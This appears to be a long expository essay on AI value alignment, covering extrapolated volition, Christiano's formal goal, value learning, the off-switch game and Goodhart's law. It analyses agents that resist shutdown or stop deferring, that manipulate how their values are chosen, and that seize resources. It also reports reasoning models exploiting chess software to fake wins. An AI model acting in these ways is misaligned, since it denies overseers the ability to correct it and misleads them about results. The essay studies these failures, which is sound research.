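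The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly. A clear, strong wish among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also sets a lower bar for preventing things than for bringing them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable and muddled to give a reliable answer, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

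The programmers do not have to get all of this right, because the procedure is only a starting point. Once it works well enough, the AI can determine what procedure people would want instead and adopt that one. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid binding everyone forever to a few moral principles that the programmers happened to like. Partway through the essay, he makes his rules about agreement optional, because requiring broad agreement could make the programmers' mistakes hard to remove.

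But "what we would wish if we knew more" is an English description of a procedure. Yudkowsky thinks it is hopeless to write such an extrapolation as an ordinary program, and assumes that programmers will teach an AI to do it. Until they do, the procedure remains unspecified.

### Christiano's formal version

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to specify one completely. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, does not claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI. He claims only that, to his knowledge, his was the first precise goal to be "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. His summary on the LessWrong forum, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion beneath it describe the construction:

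1. The designers specify a person. They record data about one human brain, such as brain scans, and define H as the model that an exhaustive search would select to explain the data. H is a mathematical object that gives the person's response to any input.
2. They specify a computer, T, with unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, will do.
3. They define a hypothetical interaction in which H writes programs for T and sees the results. H can use T to create a pleasant place to work, add colleagues, simulate worlds like Earth, and think for as long as necessary about what should happen.
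4. The interaction ends when H outputs a number. This number is U, the utility that the agent tries to maximise.

H, T and the rules of their interaction fix U even if nobody runs the procedure, just as the definition of pi fixes its digits.

U is an unusual utility function because it takes no input. It is a fixed number, so it is not obvious how an agent could increase it. Christiano answers that the simulated people can use T to simulate the agent too, and set the number according to how it behaves. The simulated agent and the real one run the same program, so they make the same choice. An agent that follows updateless decision theory takes this into account, because it chooses as if it were deciding its program's output everywhere the program runs. Suppose the simulated people would output 0.9 if they found that the agent had helped us and 0.2 if it had not. The agent then gets a higher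 U by helping. They could also reserve the high number for an agent that replaced itself with a better design.

*Outline of Possible Sources of Values* notes that this leaves almost every question about values to the simulated person. The designer fixes only the decision theory and the ontology, the set of things the utility function is about. A later attempt to state a goal entirely in mathematics, described in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, stays closer to real events. In QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", the goal refers to what a real person would have answered, within a fixed interval, if they had received a different question.

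### Acting on a number that nobody can compute

A maximiser can act without knowing U, as long as it can estimate which action would make U higher. Similarly, someone who cannot look up the millionth digit of pi should give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, and so should pay no more than 50p for a ticket that wins £5 if the digit is 7.

Suppose the library agent has to maximise the score that the town's residents would give after ten years of study, and must decide whether to sell the town archive to pay for a reading room. It thinks there is an 80% chance that they would score the sale at 70 and a 20% chance that they would score it at 0. It is sure that they would score keeping the archive at 60. The sale's expected score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 0 = 56, so the agent keeps the archive. The residents' conclusion need not be random, since the probabilities can reflect reasoning that the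 agent has not done. The agent could instead estimate how they would rate the act of selling rather than its results, though Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, is unsure whether that is a satisfactory alternative.

Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner would already know the digit. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a player who can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of button presses would do in each possible game. But an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has to use models small enough to fit inside that world, so it will be uncertain about logical facts as well as empirical ones.

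*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) had already proposed a way to assign such probabilities. Its algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market where programs bet on mathematical statements. It adjusts the prices so that no program with a feasible running time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. When the algorithm has no feasible way to predict a digit, in the long run it gives each possible value a probability of about 10%. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and an agent that maximises U has to act well before the long run.

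Christiano argues that an agent can still have sound beliefs about U. We are confident, without running the deliberation, that torturing people would lower U, and an agent that reasons as well as we do should be too. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* objects with a variant in which the designers give the agent only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition now begins with an exhaustive search that recovers the data, so U is unchanged and we still know that torture would lower it, but the agent has no way to learn this from the definition. Plain brain scans might be almost as opaque to an agent that doesn't yet understand people.

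One reply is that the agent could notice how well people predict each other and use their predictions, or ask people questions. The commenter answers that the agent would need a usable model of a human before it could learn from people's predictions, and that we could not answer its questions about torture without a formal definition of the word. This objection has less force against an agent built from a language model, which starts with much of what humans know about each other. Such an agent would still have to connect that knowledge with the formal definition of U.

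An agent could also do harm by seizing more computers and energy, which would help it estimate and raise U, before it learns that people object. Another participant in the discussion thinks that an agent clever enough to see that taking over the world would be useful would also see that it should do so without destroying anything. They worry more that, with realistic computing power, the agent would achieve nothing.

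### Different idealisations, different answers

Moral deliberation may reach different conclusions depending on who deliberates, where and for how long, whereas the millionth digit of pi is the same whoever calculates it. Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory starting definitions may lead to different final ones, each of which endorses itself. He suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting definitions and look for a final one that stands out as best. If none does, the programmers' choice of starting definition will have determined the final one.

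The person who builds H also has to decide what to include. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. It makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but people's own capacity to go hungry also helps them sympathise with others. Any decision like this, even if it looks like an engineering choice, could change what the simulated person believes after centuries of thought. The builder must also decide how long the deliberation lasts, and people have no strong intuitions about that. The post raises the hope that the right values stand out so clearly that almost any thinker would eventually find them, but judges this too uncertain to bet the future on.

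A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* offers some everyday support for the worry, observing that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their environment, especially on the status games they play. The commenter also likes Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of morality than the proposal under discussion.

"The person" also needs a definition. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, considers definitions that rely on the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour. If the universe has a short description, that program may consist mostly of a description of the universe, which would not isolate the person. Or an agent with far greater resources may be simulating the person. The program might then pick out the simulation, and whoever runs it could decide what the "person" concludes. More data would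 not solve this problem, because it only rules out models that predict badly, and the simulation could behave exactly like the person until the deliberation starts.

It is also unclear whom the result would benefit. If people's real values are partly selfish, a simulated person who realised this might direct the agent to serve the simulation instead of the original person. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* thinks coherent extrapolated volition has a similar problem with selfish values.

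Defenders can accept much of this and still prefer an imperfect procedure to a fixed list of principles, because the procedure at least gives people a chance to discover their mistakes. Yudkowsky's design also keeps options open where people's future wishes are unpredictable. This is a sensible precaution, but it may make the AI less helpful on the questions its designers most wanted answered.

### Corruption from inside

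Even a well-chosen procedure can go wrong while it runs. Christiano's simulated person has unlimited computing power, complete control over their surroundings and no deadline. Commenters on *Formalizing value extrapolation* point out that someone in that position might create an attractive companion and never do the task, or grow bitter and give a wrong answer out of spite. Early choices about the environment could change the person's character and so affect every later choice. A community of colleagues might help to prevent this, but the person would first have to build it alone while keeping their values steady.

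Christiano replies that the person would probably start by making a pleasant place to work and finding company. He concedes that their values might change in other ways. For example, they would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Designers could test shorter deliberations on real people, although a good result after a month would be weak evidence of how a thousand years of deliberation would turn out.

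The agent itself could also corrupt the procedure. If the simulated people respond to what the agent does, it has a reason to steer them towards a definition of U that is easy to maximise. One participant in the same discussion calls this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replies that the simulated people should take no input from the agent and should not simulate it, just as they should not run any other dangerous AI. Christiano expects them to let the agent into the simulation once they are capable enough, because that is how they control it.

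Outsiders might interfere too. A commenter on *An argument against indirect normativity* agrees that a remote attacker could take control of an AI by blackmail if its designers were unprepared. The commenter adds that AIs with directly specified goals can be just as vulnerable, so the problem is not specific to indirect definitions.

### When the picture of the world changes

Even if the procedure returns a perfect answer, that answer will be stated in the concepts of one model of the world, and the agent may later adopt a different model. Peter de Blanc discusses this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's utility function scores the possible states in its model, so if the agent adopts a better model with different states, the old function no longer applies. De Blanc suggests matching each new state with a mixture of old ones, chosen so that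 actions have effects as similar as possible in the two models. The new state then gets the average utility of the old states in its mixture.

For example, a library might value a book at 1 when it is on loan and 0 when it is on the shelf, and then start to lend e-books. A reader has borrowed one but has not opened it. If the best match for this state is 60% "on loan" and 40% "on the shelf", its utility is 0.6. The method compares states only by how they behave and doesn't account for why the library wanted to lend books, so it can assign the same utility to two states that differ in what matters.

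Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, works on a closely related problem, which the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes as extending a concept sensibly to different situations, such as extending "mass" after learning about special relativity. Newton's concept could become either rest mass, which stays the same as an object speeds up, or relativistic mass, which grows with speed and is 25% greater at three-fifths of the speed of light. An agent with the goal of maximising mass in Newton's sense would have to decide whether making things move faster counts as increasing mass. Physics doesn't determine the answer, because both quantities are well defined.

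The same difficulty can arise without new physics. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), argues that people value things in their own models of the world, many of which they never observe directly. Someone who wants their friend to be happy wants more than to believe it, and an agent that maximised the belief could succeed by deceiving them. The agent must instead find whatever in its own model corresponds to "my friend is happy". There may be nothing to find if the person's model is mistaken, as when someone wants to please the ghosts of their ancestors and the agent's accurate model contains no ghosts.

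A defender of indirect normativity can leave this problem to the deliberation too. Simulated people with unlimited time could study physics, discover that ghosts don't exist, and decide what the wish to please them should become. They would then have to express their conclusions in terms the agent could connect with its own observations. Christiano's design might avoid this by returning only a number. But a commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* doubts that a self-contained computation could include an adequate map of the world, and thinks observation has to be part of the solution.

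### Learning without a perfect standard

Christiano's agent cannot question H, and Yudkowsky's AI can replace its procedure only by using the original procedure to choose the replacement. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) does not treat any source of guidance as beyond correction. One of his models is language. Correct English is not simply whatever people say, because speakers make mistakes and admit to them, and no dictionary or teacher is always right. People learn the language anyway, and sometimes end up correcting their teachers. Demski wants machines to be able to learn what they should do in a similar way.

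An agent of this kind treats feedback as evidence that may be wrong. If a librarian marks a plan as bad, the agent can doubt the mark, because she may have misread the plan. If she adds that she marks harshly when she is tired, the agent can use this to interpret her marks, but it can also doubt her explanation and any advice about how far to trust such explanations. Demski wants the agent to learn at all these levels at once and to apply what it learns at one level to the others. People should be able to correct both how it reasons and what it concludes.

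Such an agent still has to start with some way of learning, and a bad one could lead it to misread every later correction. Demski's research agenda lists requirements but gives no finished algorithm that meets them. His agent would also have no fixed U to estimate. It would have to act on its best current interpretation of what people had told it, knowing that the next correction might change that interpretation as well as the answer.

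## Inferring the value from evidence and acting under uncertainty about it

An agent that is unsure what people value can consider several possibilities at once and weigh each by its probability. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed building agents this way. The designers give the agent a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities on evidence. The agent then takes the action with the highest average score, allowing for uncertainty both about what will happen and about which candidate is correct. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises

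Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u P(u is correct | w) × u(w)

where e is the evidence so far, w is a way the world might be, and u is a candidate function. Dewey, in *value loading*, gives the simple example of an AI that completely trusts its programmers. If they have said that giving people cake is better than giving them death, the AI favours the candidates that agree.

Suppose the library agent gives probability p to the town's true values and 1 − p to recorded visits. Plan D, the reading clubs, then averages 70p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 10p. Plan E, paying people to walk in and out, averages 100 − 200p. The agent prefers D once p exceeds 20/190, or about 0.105. It can be nearly 90% sure that the town only wants visits and still reject E, because E would be so bad if the agent were wrong.

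This threshold depends on the units, which are arbitrary. A designer could multiply every visits score by ten without changing the preferences that candidate represents. The agent would then choose D over E only if p exceeded 0.54. Someone therefore has to decide how much a point on one candidate's scale is worth on another's, and the evidence may not settle this.

The method fails if no candidate penalises E. Suppose the only alternative to recorded visits is the number of different people who come in, which scores D at 75 and E at 90. Both candidates rank E first, so every weighted average of them does too. Evidence can only move probability between the included candidates, and it can't raise the probability of one that started at zero.

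The agent may also be able to influence the evidence. According to *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), an agent that updates its values is selecting the values it will later have, which gives it a reason to interfere with the selection. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) finds that an agent that judges its results by whichever function it ends up learning may choose an action that is worse under every candidate function. For example, suppose a plan scores 10 for children's reading and 2 for the archive, and the residents, if left alone, will say that only the archive matters. The agent then expects a score of 2. If it spends some of the budget persuading them that only children's reading matters, the scores fall to 9 and 1, but it expects a score of 9. It therefore persuades them, although the result is worse under both candidates.

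An agent that treats the residents' values as a fact it cannot change has no such incentive, because it knows the campaign would only make their answers less informative. This remedy is less useful when persuasion actually changes what people value.

### Learning from what people do

People reveal something about their values through their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function that scores each step it takes, and it looks for a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the person is maximising.

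A common version uses the model of noisy choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, gives the rule for adjusting the weights. For each feature, the program compares how often it appears in people's actual choices with how often the current weights predict it. If commuters use a motorway on one trip in ten and the weights predict three in ten, the program lowers the weight on motorways. It keeps adjusting the weights until the predicted and actual frequencies match. AI companies use people's judgements as evidence in a similar way when they fit reward models to ratings.

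*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning would come to want coffee itself, when it should only learn that the person wants it. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of maximising the person's reward. The second is that the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it, since a good teacher would also show it where the spare beans are and what to do if the pot burns.

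"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the problem of inferring a human's values as a game between the human and a robot, later also called an assistance game. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible reward functions before it sees any evidence.

In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose that θ is 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. From that choice, a robot that initially considered every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely would infer that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that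 she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by choosing items that teach the robot her values than by acting as an expert working alone would.

Such games are hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs exponentially less computation and works without the assumption that the human is rational. In its solutions to larger games, the human again taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching.

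### The off-switch game

An agent that maximises a fixed function usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot raise its score once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether the agent's uncertainty about the human's values removes this reason. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

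Suppose the library agent wants to rebuild the children's room. It thinks there is a 0.7 probability that this is worth +40 to the town and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −60. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent goes ahead, the expected value is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10. If it defers to a librarian who knows the plan's value and never errs, she will approve a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28.

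Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever kind of plan it is. Deferring then yields

0.7 × (1 − e) × 40 − 0.3 × e × 60 = 28 − 46e

which beats acting only while e is below 18/46, or about 0.39.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for the robot than its other options. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action it is considering could be either good or bad. The reasoning resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision, given certain assumptions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) offers a similar guarantee for agents that refine their own values before choosing.

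But the robot has to treat the human's decision as evidence. If it expected her to press the switch at random, as lightning might strike, deferring would never beat the better of acting and switching off. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

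They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the librarian's odds of approving a plan worth U are e^(U/20) to 1, where e is now the base of natural logarithms, she stops the good plan about 12% of the time and approves the bad one about 5%. Deferring to her yields about 23.8, still far more than acting does.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will defer to the human but will be too inefficient to be useful, so a designer cannot just maximise the robot's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this inefficiency increases with the number of actions the robot can choose from, because the robot needs to know something about the human's values to decide which action to propose.

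### Objections to the guarantee

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that one programming error can remove a system's incentive to obey. In its example game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty system values the risky action at 2 if θ is 0 and at 54 if θ is 1. Both values are higher than 1, so the system prefers the risky action and nothing the human does can change its choice, even though it is properly uncertain about θ. The library agent had the same problem when both of its candidates favoured E.

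In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average. A shutdown button does not help if the system decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience, she can order the safe action and then press the button if the system disobeys, which gives her an expected 0.9. But a faulty system may find a way to avoid the states in which the button works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the system should have no incentive to remove it.

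Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the guarantee can fail without a programming error. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a sensible agent would allow for mistakes and may then be rational to refuse free information. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes also sometimes refuse free information, because it might mislead them.

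Neth's other objection is that even a small chance of error can stop an agent from deferring to a human. Rob, an AI assistant, thinks that a hotel booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If Rob has a probability ε of getting the wrong answer, because he mishears Alice or she deceives herself, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so he books without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%. The library agent could tolerate an error rate of 39% because it was much less sure about its plan.

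At an error rate of 2%, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but he would make the booking regardless of what she said. He values information, but deferring to her also means giving up the option of ignoring her answer. Neth accepts that Rob's behaviour is sensible if his prior is reasonable. But Rob was made uncertain because designers don't know how to write down the right reward function, and the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down.

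Proofs that an agent will defer to a human need conditions that rule out such cases. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure that an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should. For example, the human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know what the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

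Learning reduces that uncertainty. Suppose the library agent studies the town until it is 98% sure that the new children's room is worth +40. Acting is then worth 38 and deferring 39.2 − 40.4e, so the agent defers only if the librarian errs less than 3% of the time. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from her, deferring has no further benefit, and it will act on its average estimate of the value even if some uncertainty remains. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The agent might also learn enough to stop deferring without her help, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information could disable its switch, consult those sources, and then decide.

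It isn't always bad for an agent to stop deferring to people. As they point out, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The danger is that an agent whose candidate values are all wrong will also finish learning, and will stop deferring when people most need to correct it.

### Separating wants from mistakes

To learn from the librarian's choices, the agent needs to know which of them are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't work this out from her behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so includes all her biases. The agent sees only the policy p(R), and many different pairs of planner and reward function produce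 the same policy.

Suppose the librarian keeps buying crime novels. Each row of the table predicts exactly the same purchases.

| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, with ordinary biases | Readers' enjoyment | Find books that readers enjoy more |
| Behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Have her carry on exactly as before |
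| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing what she does |
| The sensible planner, but with every reward reversed | Readers' displeasure | Find books that readers hate |

More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the agent knows her policy perfectly. If the agent can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, it loses at least half as much under some reward function as the worst policy could.

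Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Arbital does, by program length. One short instruction is enough to compute the policy from a pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The second, third and fourth rows add almost nothing to the policy, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

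This last claim is a conjecture, supported by examples instead of a proof. The whole result also depends on the choice of programming language, since someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a very short code. But the fifth row does not depend on the conjecture. In any ordinary language, reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few symbols, so preferring simpler explanations is not enough to distinguish what the librarian wants from its exact opposite.

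People infer each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An agent could be given these assumptions, or could perhaps learn them from human writing. But writing is also behaviour, so an agent that interprets "I wish I hadn't bought that" as admitting a mistake is already relying on such an assumption. People's assumptions also differ between cultures, and their judgements of their own values can change with the order in which they are asked questions.

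### What would make the reward identifiable

Even the behaviour of a person who never makes mistakes leaves some doubt about what she wants. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well, and they work out which functions do so for several kinds of data.

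Suppose a man takes the bus to the library every day because he likes to read there. A function that gives 1 for reading at the library predicts this, but so does one that gives 1 for boarding the bus and 0 for reading. In general, one can choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β × E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation and β is the discount on future reward. This is potential-based shaping. In the example, β is 1 and Φ is 1 at the library and 0 elsewhere, which moves the reward from reading to boarding. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour depends only on how the available actions compare with one another, and shaping raises or lowers them all equally.

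The difference is harmless until the bus company changes the route. An agent that learned the second function will then put the man on a bus to the wrong place. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour does not limit the reward for events that never occur, and a powerful agent may cause such events.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, for someone who chooses almost optimally, the reward is otherwise unique up to shaping. Extra assumptions can remove the remaining ambiguity. If the reward depends only on the situation and not on the action, behaviour determines it up to a constant, as long as actions affect what happens next in a suitable way. Knowing the true reward for one "anchor" action in every situation is also enough, according to *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025). A researcher who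 only wants to reproduce the behaviour can choose the anchor's reward arbitrarily, but an agent that has to serve the person in new circumstances needs the true reward, which is part of what it is trying to learn.

Experiments are another option. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests observing how people's behaviour changes between environments. For example, a researcher could reroute the bus and see whether the man still boards it. In games, where each player responds to the others, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that recovering the exact reward can be impossible and aims only for one that leads to roughly the same responses.

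These results mostly assume a known planner, usually near-perfect choice with random noise. They reduce uncertainty about what a nearly rational person values, but they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can include the effects of a person's beliefs or constraints if the model omits them, and that accurate predictions are not enough to show what someone wants.

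### Choosing for the worst case

An agent that cannot settle on one candidate, or on the right probabilities, could compare actions by their lowest score under any candidate and choose the action for which that score is highest. With the true values and recorded visits as candidates, the lowest scores for plans A to E are 50, 58, 66, 70 and −100, so the library agent picks D. It would pick D even if it thought the true values were a thousand times less likely than recorded visits, whereas an agent that compared probability-weighted averages would then pick E.

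But an unlikely candidate can also stop the agent from doing anything useful. Suppose the designers add a candidate under which any change to the library's routine is a disaster. Plans B to E now have terrible worst-case scores, so the agent always keeps the usual hours. If the usual hours also score terribly under another candidate, the agent's best option may be to do nothing at all.

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) applies worst-case choice to an idealised agent that is uncertain about how the world works, including what earns reward. The agent considers only a set of sufficiently probable models, and the designers decide how large that set is. A larger set is more likely to include the true model but makes the agent more cautious. To avoid paralysis, the agent can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a trusted human. Cohen and Hutter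 prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. It eventually performs at least roughly as well as the mentor, and it asks for help less and less often. The mentor has to do the work while the agent is still too cautious to act.

Pessimism does not help if the agent considers both a reward function R and its opposite, −R. The worst score for any option is then −|R|, which is highest when R is 0. The agent will therefore neither help nor harm the librarian's readers until someone gives it an assumption that rules out −R.

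## What goes wrong when a stand-in is maximised

Designers can choose one measurable score and have the agent maximise it, instead of inferring what people value. The library agent maximised recorded visits, so it chose plan E, paying people to walk in and out. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone relies on them for control. People now usually quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

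### Four ways a proxy can fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the true value are imperfectly correlated. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

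In extremal Goodhart, selection moves outside the range in which the correlation held, as with plan E. Demski and Garrabrant think this form is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the value are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measures the effect in language models, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting for a high reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

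Adversarial Goodhart is the deliberate manipulation of a measure. For example, staff who fear that their branch will close might record visits that never happened. An AI system can also manipulate its own score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a later experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a chess program. Once models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had inferred that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win.

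### The optimiser's curse

Even when every estimate is right on average, the highest one is usually too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. Suppose ten plans have the same true value, and the library estimates each with an independent random error that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is also the one with the largest error. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54, so the chosen plan will, on average, be worth 1.54 less than its estimate.

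| Number of equally good plans | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

All the plans here are equally good, so the curse only makes the agent expect too much of the one it picks. It leads to bad choices when some estimates are less reliable than others, because the least reliable ones are the most likely to be far too high.

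*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to use Bayesian statistics to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose plans of a certain kind have an average value of 50, with a standard deviation of 10. One plan has an estimate of 70 with a typical error of 20, and another has an estimate of 65 with a typical error of 5. The corrected estimate is

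50 + 10² / (10² + error²) × (estimate − 50)

which is 54 for the first plan and 62 for the second. The agent should therefore choose the second plan. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to beat because this sort of correction is available. But the agent needs to know how large the errors tend to be and how they are distributed.

### When large errors are common

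The harm from maximising a proxy depends heavily on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a simple model in which the proxy is the true value plus an error. They find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors follow a bell curve. But when very large errors are common enough relative to very large true values, the proxy and the true value become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

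To see why, suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares errors that follow the same bell curve with errors that follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape but makes very large errors far more common.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, bell-curve errors | Expected true value, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
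| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With Cauchy errors, a plan that scores 10 almost certainly scores that high because of a large error, since plans that are really ten standard deviations better than average are extremely rare. An agent that searches harder finds plans with larger errors and loses the benefit it got from a moderate search.

In this example the true value only falls back to the average. As long as the errors are unrelated to the true value, choosing the highest score can't be worse on average than choosing at random. Maximisation does real damage only if high scores go with bad outcomes, as they do for plan E.

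### Leaving something out

Competition for resources can produce this connection. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that people care about, each with a lowest possible level. People always want more of every feature, but the features all draw on the same limited resources. The agent maximises a proxy that counts only some of the features.

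If the agent reaches a state that maximises the proxy, every feature that the proxy does not count will be at its lowest level. If one of these features were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so it could not already have been at its maximum.

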